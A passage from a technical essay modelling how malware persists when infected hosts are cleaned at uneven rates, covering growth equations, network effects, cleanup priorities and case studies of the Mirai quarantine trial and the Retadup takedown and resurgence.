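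Two kinds of malware with the same R0 can spread at very different speeds. Let J(t) be the number of new infections per day at time t. The hosts infected at that time are those that caught the malware a days earlier and still have it, for every age a, and each infects β others a day. Therefore

J(t) = β ∫₀^∞ J(t − a) S(a) da.

If new infections grow in proportion to exp(rt), dividing both sides by exp(rt) leaves

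1 = β ∫₀^∞ exp(−ra) S(a) da.

At r = 0 the right-hand side is R0. It falls as r increases, so r is positive exactly when R0 is above 1. But the factor exp(−ra) gives less weight to new infections that occur late in a host's infection, so the value of r depends on the whole shape of S(t).

With a constant hazard the integral is 1/(g + r), so r = β − g. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 109 days and β = 0.02, this gives growth of 1.1% a day. In the two-group example the equation becomes

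1 = 0.02 × [0.9/(0.1 + r) + 0.1/(0.001 + r)],

and its positive solution is r = 0.0014, or 0.14% a day. The number of infections doubles every 64 days in the exponential model but only every 16 months in the two-group example. If every infection lasted exactly 109 days, the number would grow by 1.7% a day, which fits what Wearing and colleagues found for tightly clustered infectious periods.

| | Two-group example | Exponential, mean 109 days | Exponential, average of the hosts' rates |
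|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 0.22 |
| Long-run growth rate r per day | 0.0014 | 0.0108 | −0.0701 |
| Infected hosts after 30 days | 225 | 1,380 | 122 |
| Infected hosts after one year | 248 | 52,000 | 0 |

*Three models with β = 0.02 a day, each starting with 1,000 new infections and plenty of uninfected hosts.*

The two-group outbreak shrinks before it grows. Of the original 1,000 infections, 900 are on fast hosts and soon end, so the total falls to about 165 after ten weeks. The outbreak then grows slowly from the remaining hosts, taking 3.7 years to return to 1,000 infections. A defender who watched the first two months might reasonably think the outbreak was ending. The model that averages the hosts' rates describes the early decline fairly well but is wrong about persistence. The exponential with the correct mean predicts persistence correctly, but after a year it predicts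 about 200 times too many infections.

Growth is slow because the slow hosts pass the malware on over several years. Epidemiologists call the time between a host's infection and an infection it causes the generation interval. With a constant β, the generation interval has the density w(a) = S(a)/E[T], which is also the density of infection ages in a steady-state snapshot. Its mean is therefore 918 days in the two-group example and 109 days for an exponential distribution with the same mean removal time.

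Dividing the growth equation by R0 gives 1/R0 = ∫ w(a) exp(−ra) da. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* extends this form to groups with different contact patterns. Epidemiologists often use the equation to calculate R0 from r, because they can see a new outbreak's growth in case counts but not its R0. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, warned that this calculation is ambiguous because different assumptions about generation intervals lead to different equations.

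The ambiguity is serious when removal is uneven. A modeller who observed long-run growth of 0.14% a day, knew the mean removal time was 109 days and assumed a constant hazard would calculate R0 = 1 + 109r = 1.16. Blocking 14% of transmission would then seem enough to end the outbreak, but the true R0 is 2.18, so ending it would require blocking 54%.

The variance of the generation interval corrects most of this error. *A practical generation-interval-based approach to inferring the strength of epidemics* recommends estimating both the mean and the variance, and *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the formula for intervals that follow a gamma distribution. With mean G and standard deviation s it is

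R0 = (1 + rs²/G)^(G²/s²).

In the two-group example, G is 918 days and s is 996 days, and the formula gives 2.21, very close to the true value. But estimating G and s requires good data on infections that last for years, which a one-year study does not provide. Estimating them from observed chains of infection is also difficult because, as *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* explains, the observed intervals differ from those used in the equation.

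The growth equation also gives the speed of spread when R0 is infinite. For S(t) = (1 + t/10)^(−1/2) without device retirement, β = 0.005 gives r = 0.00066 a day, so the number of infections doubles every 2.9 years. Retiring devices at this rate r exactly cancels the growth, and 1/r is the 4.2-year lifetime at which R0 passed 1. At β = 0.0005, R0 is still infinite, but doubling takes about 250 years, and no real population of computers would stay the same for long enough to show such growth.

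### Chance extinction and slow decline

The growth equation also gives the risk that malware above the threshold dies out by chance. Let p be the probability that one infection starts an outbreak that lasts. An infection of length T causes a random number of others with mean βT, and each of those starts a lasting outbreak with the same probability p. The chance that none of them does is

1 − p = E[exp(−βpT)].

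If we rewrite the right-hand side in terms of S(t), we get the growth equation with βp in place of r. Therefore p = r/β, so slow growth comes with a high risk of early extinction.

At β = 0.02, the probability that an introduced infection leads to a lasting outbreak is 54% for exponential removal times with a mean of 109 days, but only 7% in the two-group example. In that example, the probability is 59% if the infection begins on a slow host and 1.4% if it begins on a fast one. Several failed introductions are therefore weak evidence that R0 is below 1.

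Uneven removal makes established malware last longer. Ball and colleagues proved that, in a well-mixed SIS population, outbreaks that start from one infection have the same average duration for all removal-time distributions with the same mean. If fewer outbreaks take hold, those that do must last longer to keep the average the same. In a large population, the average time until an established infection disappears is proportional to 1/p. This time is between seven and eight times as long with the removal times in the two-group example as with exponential ones. This assumes that the removal time for each new infection is drawn independently, even if the host was infected before. In an earlier simulation with 200 hosts, Neal found that infections took longer to die out when removal times varied more.

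The shape of S(t) also affects how fast malware declines below the threshold. At β = 0.005 in the two-group example, R0 is 0.55 and the growth equation gives r = −0.00048. The number of infected hosts eventually halves every four years, while an exponential model with the same mean gives a halving time of five and a half months. *Stability of SIS Spreading Processes in Networks with Non-Markovian Transmission and Recovery* (Ogura and Preciado, 2016) similarly derives a minimum rate of decline for spread on networks and shows that this minimum changes with the shape of the removal-time distribution. The result covers removal times built from exponential stages, a class that includes the two-group example.

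If S(t) has a heavy tail in the strict sense, the integral in the growth equation is infinite for every negative r. The number of infected hosts then falls more slowly than any exponential, because it always includes the original infections that remain. A defender who has pushed R0 below 1 may therefore see little change for years, and cannot tell from the slow decline how far below the threshold the malware is.

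## How contact networks and permanently slow hosts change the result

Persistence depends only on the mean removal time if hosts mix at random, so that an infected machine never runs short of new targets, and if the length of an infection does not depend on which machine caught it. These assumptions often fail for malware. A worm that spreads through shared folders can reach only a few machines, and a server that nobody maintained last year is probably still neglected. In both cases, uneven removal usually hinders spread. The main exception is when the hosts that are slow to remove malware are also easy to infect or well connected.

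### Transmission across a single link

Suppose that an infected host attacks each of its contacts at a rate of β per day and that removal leaves a host immune, as in the SIR model. If an infection lasts T days, the chance that no attack crosses a given link in that time is exp(−βT). Averaged over all removal times, the infection crosses a link with probability

q = 1 − E[exp(−βT)].

With exponential removal at rate g, an infection crosses a link with probability β/(β + g). If β = 0.02 per link in the two-group example, this probability is 0.02/0.12 = 0.167 for an infection on a fast host and 0.02/0.021 = 0.952 for one on a slow host. The average is 0.9 × 0.167 + 0.1 × 0.952 = 0.245. It would be 0.686 if removal times followed a single exponential distribution with the same mean of 109 days, and 0.887 if every infection lasted exactly 109 days.

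The ordering follows from Jensen's inequality. The probability that the infection fails to cross, exp(−βT), is a convex function of T, so its average over varying values of T is higher than its value at the average T. More variation around the same mean therefore raises this probability. After 150 days, a slow host has a 95% chance of having already infected any given contact, and its remaining years add almost nothing because it cannot infect that contact again.

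If each newly reached host has three further contacts, each infection causes 3q new infections on average. This average is 0.74 in the two-group example, so the malware dies out, and 2.06 with exponential removal, so it can spread. To reach the threshold, the two-group malware would need a β of 0.036 per link, almost eight times the 0.0046 needed with exponential removal.

The handicap shrinks as hosts gain contacts. In the next table, the total attack rate per infected host stays at 0.02 a day while the number of links sharing it grows.

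| Further contacts per host | Two-group example | Exponential, mean 109 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Random mixing | 2.18 | 2.18 |

*Average number of new infections per infection when removal leaves hosts immune.*

The two-group malware needs at least 14 further contacts per host to spread, while the exponential version needs two. Random mixing is a fair approximation for the part of Conficker's spread that came from scanning the whole internet for targets, but a poor one for malware that spreads only through shared files or a short list of trusted machines.

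Wilkinson and Sharkey (2017), in *Impact of the infectious period on epidemics*, proved a much more general result. If two distributions of removal times have the same mean and their survival curves cross exactly once, then on any fixed network without reinfection, the one with more very short and very long infections never gives the malware a better chance of reaching a chosen set of hosts by a chosen date. The two-group curve and the exponential cross once, after about nine months, so the theorem covers them. They also point out that variation alone can make an epidemic arbitrarily small. If nearly all infections end immediately and a tiny share last extremely long, the mean can stay the same while almost no host passes the malware on.

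The theorem assumes that attacks are at least as likely early in an infection as later, which is true when β is constant. Its result can fail for malware that lies dormant. A worm that waited 30 days on each host before attacking would never spread if every infection lasted exactly 20 days. But uneven removal with the same 20-day mean would leave some hosts infected long enough to pass it on.

### Percolation and its correction

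The threshold of 3q = 1 is a special case of a result from percolation theory, which studies what remains connected when each link of a network is kept only with some probability. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002), kept each link with probability q and found that a large outbreak becomes possible when q exceeds

E[k] / E[k(k − 1)],

where k is a host's number of contacts. If every host has four contacts, the critical value is 4/12, or one third. It falls when contacts are uneven, because an infection that follows a link is more likely to arrive at a well-connected host. If half the hosts had one contact and half had seven, the average would still be four but the critical value would be 0.19, and the two-group malware could spread after all.

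The formula assumes that the network is locally tree-like, meaning it has so few short loops that different chains of infection rarely meet early in an outbreak. This assumption fails when the computers in an office all use the same shared folders. Some attacks then reach hosts that another neighbour has already infected, so 3q overstates the number of new infections. Wilkinson and Sharkey's theorem also holds for networks with loops, so loops change the threshold but not the direction of the effect.

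Newman's further claim that variation between hosts "makes no difference whatsoever" once q is known is only partly true. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that percolation gives the right threshold and the right final size of a large outbreak, but overestimates the probability that one occurs if removal times vary. The overestimate comes from treating a host's links as independent when they all share the same removal time. A host that is cleaned quickly tends to infect none of its contacts, while one that is cleaned slowly tends to infect them all.

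In the simplest example, every host has two contacts. Half of all infections end immediately, and the other half last long enough to infect both contacts. An outbreak therefore stops at the first host with probability 1/2. Percolation with q = 0.5 gives 1/4, because it treats transmission to each contact as independent.

The gap is also large for the two-group removal times. On a tree-like network with four contacts per host and β = 0.05 per link, q is 0.398, just above the threshold. A large outbreak eventually infects 53% of hosts, but infecting one random host has only a 35% chance of starting such an outbreak. Percolation gives 53% for both the share of hosts infected and the chance of a large outbreak.

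In *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population*, Miller extended the correction to any source of uneven infectivity and tested it in simulations of 100,000 hosts with an average of four contacts each. With q held fixed, changing the spread of removal times altered the chance of a large outbreak but not its size. Uneven susceptibility makes large outbreaks smaller without changing their probability. Miller argues that loops matter mainly at intermediate values of q, because at low values the infection seldom travels all the way around a loop, and at high values an outbreak is nearly certain once any neighbour is infected. The simulations did not test this argument because their networks had few short loops.

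### When hosts can catch the malware again

Much of the handicap disappears if hosts can be reinfected after removal, because a slow host can then infect the same neighbour many times. With β = 0.02 per link, a fast neighbour is cleaned after ten days on average and reinfected about 50 days later, so it is infected roughly 17 times during the 1,000 days that the slow host stays infected.

The difference can be calculated exactly for two linked machines, one of which catches the malware, by adding up the infected days on both until the pair is clean. If removal brings immunity, the total averages 109 × (1 + q) days, which is 136 days with two-group removal times and 184 with exponential ones. If machines can be reinfected and the length of each infection is drawn independently, the average is 109 × (1 + 2.18), or 347 days, with either distribution. Ball and colleagues proved this for groups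 of any size. In a population of households whose members infect one another at an extra rate, they found that the SIS threshold and endemic level depend only on the mean removal time, whereas the SIR threshold depends on the shape of the distribution.

On a sparse network, reinfection still does not fully restore random mixing. Parshani, Carmi and Havlin (2009), in *Epidemic threshold for the SIS model on random networks*, calculated how often a host reinfects the neighbour that infected it. The neighbour must recover first, and another host may infect it before the original host does. For random networks with an average of four contacts, the critical probability that an infection crosses a link is 0.25 in the SIR model and 0.20 in the mean-field approximation, which ignores these limits on reinfection. Parshani and colleagues found about 0.226 for long infections. Their calculation gives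 every infection the same length, so it measures the effect of the network but reveals little about uneven removal.

Sparse contacts therefore slow malware mainly when removal includes fixing the vulnerability it used. If owners only delete the file, the mean removal time remains a better guide.

### Slow infections and slow hosts

In an SIS model with random mixing, the two-group removal times can arise in two ways. The removal time may be drawn anew at each infection, with a 10% chance of being slow for any host, or the same 10% of hosts may always be slow. The QSnatch customers at the Dutch provider included examples of both. The random email delays could have affected anybody, while the customer who rarely read the mailbox would probably react late again.

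At β = 0.02, R0 is 2.18 in both cases, because a new infection has a 10% chance of being slow when almost all hosts are uninfected.

The endemic levels are far apart. Let i be the share of hosts infected in the steady state. If durations are drawn afresh, new infections appear at a rate of βi(1 − i) per host and last E[T] on average, and the product of the two must equal i:

i = βi(1 − i)E[T], so i = 1 − 1/R0 = 54%.

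Ball and colleagues showed that this level does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

If slowness is permanent, each group needs its own balance. Every uninfected host catches the malware at the rate Λ = βi. In a group with removal rate gⱼ, the infected share xⱼ satisfies Λ(1 − xⱼ) = gⱼxⱼ, which gives

xⱼ = Λ/(Λ + gⱼ).

Adding up the groups, weighted by their sizes fⱼ, must give back i = Λ/β. Dividing by i leaves

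1 = β Σ fⱼ/(Λ + gⱼ) = 0.02 × [0.9/(0.1 + Λ) + 0.1/(0.001 + Λ)].

This is the growth equation from the two-group example with Λ in place of r, so Λ is 0.0014 a day and i is 0.0014/0.02, or about 7%. Among the slow hosts, 59% are infected, compared with 1.4% of the fast hosts. The slow hosts make up a tenth of the population but carry 82% of all infections.

Prevalence is so much lower with permanently slow hosts because fewer of them are left to infect as the malware spreads. Once more than half of the slow hosts are infected, they make up only 4% of the hosts that can still be infected, and the average new infection lasts 54 days instead of 109. When each infection draws a new removal time, any host can become a slow case, and long infections accumulate until half the population has one.

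This can mislead anyone who estimates R0 from an endemic infection. A modeller who saw 7% of hosts infected and used the formula i = 1 − 1/R0 would get an R0 of 1.08 and conclude that blocking 7% of transmission would end the infection, when it would actually take 54%. Following a cohort of new infections would give the same wrong estimate, because their average removal time of 54 days multiplied by the transmission rate of 0.02 per day is also 1.08. A cohort gives the removal times relevant to the threshold only if its hosts are infected while most slow hosts are still uninfected.

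### Slow hosts that are easier to infect

Neglect is likely to make machines easier to infect as well as slower to clean. With Conficker, for example, missing updates on unlicensed copies of Windows had both effects.

Let μ be a host's susceptibility relative to the average host, so that the mean of μ is 1. A new infection then lands on a host with probability proportional to μ, and

R0 = βE[μT] = β(E[T] + Cov(μ, T)),

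where the covariance is positive if slow hosts are easier to infect. Suppose that slow hosts are three times as easy to infect as the average host. They receive 30% of new infections at the start instead of 10%, and R0 is 0.02 × (0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 10) = 6.1. If they were only a third as easy to infect as average, perhaps because they sat behind a firewall, R0 would be 0.86 and the malware would die out.

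| | Drawn afresh | Permanent | Permanent, slow hosts three times as susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 6.14 |
| Transmission to block to end it | 54% | 54% | 84% |
| Share of hosts infected | 54% | 7% | 10% |
| Slow share of current infections | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| New infections per day per 1,000 hosts | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a new infection | 109 days | 54 days | 68 days |

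*Endemic states of the two-group example with β = 0.02 a day and random mixing.*

The correlation nearly triples R0 but raises prevalence only from 7% to 10%, because most of the slow hosts were already infected. Prevalence is therefore a poor guide to how hard such malware would be to eliminate.

Clancy (2017), in *Persistence time of SIS infections in heterogeneous populations and networks*, derives the corresponding formula for hosts that differ in infectivity and susceptibility but all recover at the same rate. If hosts differ in only one of these traits, R0 doesn't change. If they differ in both, R0 rises when the more infectious hosts are also more susceptible and falls when they are less susceptible. A long removal time affects R0 in the same way as high infectivity.

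### Slow hosts with few or many contacts

A neglected machine may also have few contacts. If contacts work in both directions, a host with half as many contacts is half as likely to catch the malware and infects others at half the rate, so its contribution to R0 is proportional to the square of its number of contacts. If a is a host's number of contacts divided by the average, then R0 = βE[a²T].

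If the slow hosts in the two-group example make half as many contacts as the average host, R0 drops from 2.18 to 0.70. The malware persists only if the slow hosts make at least about 63% as many contacts as the average host. If they make twice as many, R0 is 8.1. A forgotten file server may therefore help the malware persist when a forgotten test machine with the same removal time would not, because the server makes more contacts.

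On a fixed network, one well-connected host can be enough to keep an infection going. In *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) analysed a hub whose neighbours have no other links. In the SIS model, the hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting one another if the number of neighbours exceeds (g/β)². If β = 0.02 and g = 0.1 a day for every host, the hub needs more than 25 neighbours. In the SIR model, the hub can be infected only once, so it cannot sustain the infection this way.

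A slow hub is far more dangerous. Suppose it has 100 fast neighbours. When someone cleans the hub, each neighbour has a one-in-six chance of being infected, and an infected neighbour has a one-in-six chance of reinfecting the hub before being cleaned itself. The probability that none of the 100 reinfects the hub is (35/36)¹⁰⁰, or 6%. On average, the hub therefore goes through about 17 infections of 1,000 days each, and the cluster keeps the malware for about 46 years.

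Temporary immunity makes a single hub less able to sustain an infection, but the infection may still persist. In *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power–Law Networks*, He, Dhara and Mukherjee (2026) studied networks in which the number of contacts follows a power law and recovered hosts become vulnerable again after a while, as patched computers may when a new flaw appears. They proved that large networks of this kind have no positive epidemic threshold, although physicists had expected one. The infection persists at any positive transmission rate because hubs surrounded by other hubs preserve it. The proof applies to links that stay in place. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras caution that human contacts change too quickly for their own result to matter much, but links between a server and its clients may last for years.

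### Time to extinction

In a finite population even an endemic infection eventually disappears, when by chance all hosts are clean at once. With N hosts, random mixing and durations drawn afresh, the average time until this happens grows roughly as exp(AN), where

A = ln R0 − 1 + 1/R0.

For R0 = 2.18, A is 0.238, so every ten additional hosts multiply the expected time until the infection dies out by about ten. Ball and colleagues showed that the shape of the removal-time distribution does not affect A. If hosts draw a new removal time at each infection, uneven removal makes an established infection last longer by a constant factor.

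Permanent differences between hosts greatly shorten the time to extinction. Clancy proved that uneven infectivity or uneven susceptibility lowers A. In one of Clancy's examples, where half of the hosts are 50 times as infectious as the others and R0 is 1.5, A falls from 0.072 to 0.038. At 500 hosts, a model without this difference would overestimate the time to extinction by a factor of roughly 30 million.

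Clancy's method also works for permanent differences in removal rate, where it gives

A = Σ fⱼ ln(1 + Λ/gⱼ) − i.

In the two-group example, survival time grows exponentially at a rate of 0.030 per added host instead of 0.238, so it takes 77 additional hosts to multiply the time by ten. If one random host in a network of 100 catches the malware and durations are drawn afresh, the malware lasts more than a billion years on average. If ten of the hosts are permanently slow, it lasts 4.4 years on average, although R0 is 2.18 in both cases. In the second case, most introductions fail quickly, and those that take hold last roughly half a century. With 300 hosts the average is around 900 years, longer than any network will exist, so the distinction affects survival mainly in small organisations.

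Below the threshold, chance matters less and the oldest infections matter more. In an endemic population of 100,000 hosts, some of them permanently slow, about 5,900 hosts are both slow and infected. If a patch stopped all transmission, the last infection would end after about 25 years on average, calculated with the same sum that gave 31 years for a million Conficker infections. A constant-rate model with the correct mean of 109 days and the same number of infected hosts predicts less than three years.

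If the patch only reduced β to 0.005 a day, the slow hosts would still occasionally reinfect one another. The growth equation gives a halving time of four years for this β, so the last infection would disappear after about 50 years. *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2013) derives the distribution of this time for exponential removal and leaves other distributions open.

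In theory, a heavy enough tail can prevent extinction even among a handful of hosts. In *Contact Process under heavy-tailed renewals on finite graphs*, Fontes, Gomes and Sanchis (2019) modelled hosts that are each cleaned at random times, whether or not they are infected, with gaps between cleanings that follow a power law of exponent −α. At α = 0.75, where the average gap is infinite, they proved that an infection among three connected hosts always dies out, however fast it spreads, but that an infection among five has a positive chance of surviving forever, however slowly it spreads. With five hosts, there is a chance that at every moment at least one is in a gap long enough for it to reinfect the rest. Replacing the computers every few years would cut those gaps short, and the malware would eventually die out.

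## Deciding which infections to remove first

A cleanup team with limited staff can speed up removals that would soon happen anyway, or it can target infections that would otherwise last for years. If hosts mix at random, the long infections matter far more for persistence because they account for most of the mean removal time. In the two-group example with β = 0.02 a day, doubling the removal rate of the fast hosts lowers R0 from 2.18 to 2.09, while doubling the rate for the slow hosts, which are a tenth of the population, lowers it to 1.18.

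### Getting below the threshold

At β = 0.02 a day, R0 is below 1 if the mean removal time is below 50 days. The fast hosts contribute 0.9 × 10 = 9 days to that mean. If m is the mean for slow hosts, the condition is

9 + 0.1m < 50,

so m must fall below 410 days. It starts at 1,000, which means the slow hosts' removal rate has to rise by a factor of about 2.4. No amount of work on the fast hosts is enough by itself. Even if their infections ended instantly, R0 would still be 2.0, and the target for the slow hosts would only relax from 410 days to 500. If slow hosts were also three times as easy to infect as the average host, the target would tighten to 143 days.

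Slow hosts may well cost more to clean, since someone has to find them and they often have no attentive owner. Fast hosts contribute 0.18 to R0 and slow hosts contribute 2.00, and doubling a group's removal rate halves its contribution. Money spent on the slow hosts therefore reduces R0 more, unless doubling their removal rate costs over 11 times as much as doubling that of the fast hosts.

A team often can't tell which hosts are slow, but it may know how long each infection has lasted. In the two-group example, a new infection has 109 days left on average, a week-old one has 190, and a 30-day-old one has 687. Removing the oldest infections first is therefore a reasonable substitute for knowing which hosts are slow. The team could also set a strict age limit. Removing every infection that reached 528 days would lower R0 to 1, and only 5.9% of infections would ever get that old. An age limit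 works even when the tail is unknown or the mean is infinite. For the power law (1 + t/10)^(−1/2) with β = 0.005 a day, any limit under 1,200 days keeps R0 below 1.

If the same hosts are always slow, the team can patch them before they are infected. Patching 59% of the slow hosts, or 5.9% of all hosts, brings R0 down to 1. If the team chose hosts at random, it would have to patch 54% of all hosts. But if any host can become a slow case by chance, the team has no such group to patch in advance.

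Isolating an infected host can substitute for removing the infection, at least for limiting spread. *Beyond the Blacklist* (2012) models one such measure, in which a search engine drops infected websites from its results after a detection delay. This greatly reduces visitors' exposure if websites recover slowly, but does little if they recover quickly, because many infections then end before the search engine acts. Every website in the model has the same chance of recovery, so the paper compares slow populations with fast ones, but the same reasoning applies to slow and fast hosts within one population.

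These priorities can reverse on a sparse network where removal leaves hosts immune. In the earlier case of four contacts per host and β = 0.05 per link, each infection causes 1.19 others. Doubling the slow hosts' removal rate leaves that number at 1.19, because a slow host still infects nearly all its contacts. Doubling the fast hosts' rate lowers it to 0.83 and ends the outbreak. So before choosing targets, a team should know whether infected machines run out of new hosts to attack.

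### Why the median and the first week can mislead

Cleanup programmes often report a median removal time or the share of hosts cleaned within a short period. Both figures depend almost entirely on the hosts that are cleaned quickly.

| Change in removal rates | Median | Clean within a week | Left after 180 days | Left after one year | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 days | 45% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 2.18 |
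| Fast hosts, 2 times | 4 days | 68% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 2.09 |
| Fast hosts, 10 times | 0.8 days | 90% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 2.02 |
| Slow hosts, 2 times | 8 days | 45% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 1.18 |
| Slow hosts, 2.4 times | 8 days | 45% | 6.4% | 4.1% | 1.00 |

*The two-group example with β = 0.02 a day and random mixing.*

A programme that cleaned the fast hosts ten times as fast would cut the median removal time from eight days to less than one and double the share of hosts cleaned in the first week, but the malware would persist almost as easily as before. A programme that brought R0 down to the threshold would improve neither measure. Fast removal is still worthwhile because it limits the damage to the owners of those machines.

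### Quarantine and email against Mirai

Most studies of cleanup cover short periods. One of the most careful is *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), a trial on Mirai infections by Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, who worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. The provider normally put infected customers in a "walled garden", a quarantine that blocked all but 41 domains and redirected the customer's browser to a page with cleanup advice. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, or ask staff for help. The provider released them automatically after 30 days.

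From June to October 2017, the researchers followed 97 customers whom the provider quarantined with its standard message. From November 2017 to April 2018, they ran a randomised trial in which they assigned 40 customers to quarantine with a clearer, step-by-step message, 40 to an email alone and 43 to a control group that received no notice for 14 days. They also followed infected customers on two of the provider's other networks, one for businesses and one run by a cheaper subsidiary brand. Neither network sent notices about such infections.

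All these customers came from Shadowserver's daily reports. To check whether an infection had ended, the researchers also used a honeypot (a set of decoy devices) and a darknet (about 300,000 unused internet addresses that receive traffic only from scanners and misdirected connections). Mirai's scans carry a recognisable number, so the researchers could identify them in the darknet traffic. They counted an infection as never having ended if the customer reappeared in any of these records within 21 days after the two-week trial period, as 34 customers did.

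| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine, clearer message | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, standard message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Subsidiary, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

*Mirai removal in the study by Çetin and colleagues. The paper's text gives 55% for the business network.*

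Quarantine worked, as the group that received the clearer message differed significantly from the control group (log-rank test, p = 0.036). The two quarantine messages did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.197), but they are hard to compare because they were used at different times.

Email had no visible effect, but the trial could have missed a useful one. The difference of 3 percentage points has a standard error of about 9 points. Çetin and colleagues planned for groups of 40, expecting to detect differences of about 10 hours in the mean. They assumed a standard deviation of 10.95, apparently in hours, but the measured standard deviations were between 92 and 144 hours. With standard deviations like those in the control and email groups, a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 100 hours or more. Uneven removal makes averages noisy, so a sample size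 calculated without allowing for it will be far too small.

Nearly three-quarters of the control group got rid of Mirai without being notified. A restart clears Mirai from memory, and about 37% of the control infections appeared on the darknet only once or twice and vanished within an hour. Businesses probably restart their equipment less often, which would explain why they removed Mirai more slowly. QSnatch survives a restart, which helps explain why email mattered so much more for removing it.

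Only five of the 97 customers in the first study reappeared during the five months after their tracking period. This low rate of reinfection is harder to explain, because most of the vulnerable devices tested in the laboratory quickly caught Mirai again. The researchers infected seven devices, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Six were reinfected within 48 minutes on average, the router in under two minutes. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

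Interviews suggest a partial explanation. Of 60 customers who remembered reading the notice, 22 had disconnected a device and 22 had changed a password. But most control customers, who had received no advice, also stayed clean for at least 21 days. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory. The result means that a reinfection rate measured on exposed devices in a laboratory can be badly wrong for devices in homes.

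Quarantine has drawbacks for both customers and providers. Nine of the 76 customers interviewed were dissatisfied or angry, and some had lost income because they ran small businesses on a home connection. About half of the quarantined customers phoned the help desk (21 of the 40 with the clearer message and 44 of the 97 with the standard one), compared with 3 of the 40 who received only an email. These calls are expensive for a provider and give it a reason to avoid quarantine.

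### Whether quarantine shortened the tail

Quarantine sped up removals within the two weeks and also increased the share of infections removed by day 14. About 8% of infections remained at that point in the group with the clearer message, compared with 26% in the control group, a difference with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. It is unknown what would have happened to the control infections later, because the provider quarantined any control customer whom Shadowserver still reported after 14 days.

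The effect on the mean removal time depends on that missing part. Suppose that infections left at day 14 would last another 1,000 days on average in both groups. The time after day 14 would then add 260 days to the control mean and 80 days to the quarantine mean, so quarantine would reduce this part of the mean by 69%. Now suppose instead that 8% of infections in both groups are on hosts that nobody will clean for another 1,000 days, whatever the provider does, and that the other 18% of the control infections would last ten more days on average. Quarantine would then reduce this part of the mean only from 82 days to 80, or by 2%. The two-week results would be the same in both cases.

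Real Mirai infections may not have such a long tail. None of the 107 infections in the later Dutch study lasted more than 182 days, although those customers received notices. The uncertainty would matter more for malware that survives a restart.

Some quarantined customers in the trial ran a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. About 60% of customers who mentioned a scanner were clean after five days, while the others reached 60% in little more than one day. Both groups reached 90% within two weeks, so an evaluation that stopped at day five would have shown a large difference that later disappeared.

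### Retadup and removal by command

Most cleanup requires the owner to act, so neglected machines stay infected. French police avoided that problem with Retadup, a Windows worm that spreads on USB drives. Every infected machine regularly contacted a control server for instructions. Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* describes a flaw the security company found in this exchange that let a server make the worm delete itself without running any extra code on the machine.

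In July 2019 the police replaced the worm's main server with one that sent this reply. Several thousand machines connected in the first second. The FBI took down the parts of the network in the United States, and by 8 July the operators had lost control. The new server had removed more than 850,000 infections by the time Avast published its account. Each copy of the worm sent an identifier based on the hard disk's serial number, so a server could tell machines apart even when their addresses changed.

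The command reached machines that other methods tend to miss. More than 85% of the victims had no antivirus software beyond what came with Windows. Removal became almost certain for any infected machine that was online and contacted the seized server, however careless its owner. By contrast, the operations against Conficker and Sality cut off the operators but left the malware in place.

The command could not reach copies that never made contact. Lenta.ru's *Стало известно о воскрешении считавшегося побежденным опасного вируса* (2026) reports that the worm may have survived on USB sticks and on computers without internet access. Nobody has published how many copies survived. About 8,600 infections were left if the 850,000 were 99% of the total, and about 45,000 if they were 95%.

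Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026), published in November, reports that the worm is spreading CoffeeLoader, a program that installs other malware. According to The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026), someone began to re-register the worm's old domain names about two years earlier and used them to send commands again. It is unclear whether this was the original author. Kaspersky's software blocked Retadup on around 15,000 computers in the first nine months of 2026, most of them in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia.

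Antipov (2026) points out in *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* that the figure of 15,000 counts failed attempts on computers with Kaspersky's protection. These are not infections that lasted seven years, and the figure cannot be compared with the 850,000 machines cleaned in 2019. The attempts do show that the worm still reaches new machines, so working copies exist on old USB sticks or on infected computers.

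There is only indirect evidence that infections have survived. According to Antipov, a 2017 copy of the worm could still exchange commands with the revived server in August 2026. That shows an old copy would still work if someone plugged it in, but not that any particular machine has carried one since 2017. Bringing the new servers online didn't infect any machines, but it gave their owner control over any remaining copies and a use for new ones.

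A USB stick in a drawer can't contact a server and nobody scans it, so a model of Retadup should treat USB sticks as a separate group with very slow removal. The command also left cleaned computers open to reinfection from those sticks. While the police server kept responding, it would have cleaned a reinfected computer again at the next contact. Once somebody else held the domain names, reinfected computers that made contact received CoffeeLoader instead.

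A single mass removal lowers the number of infections without changing R0. Suppose that malware with the two-group removal times is growing slowly, with β = 0.02 a day, and a command removes 99% of infections, fast and slow alike. The malware would take 8.8 years to return to its former level, compared with 14 months if removal times were exponential with the same mean. Regrowth this slow could make the operation look like a permanent success for years. To lower R0, defenders have to keep the removal server and its domain names for as long as copies might survive.

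### Checks for a cleanup programme

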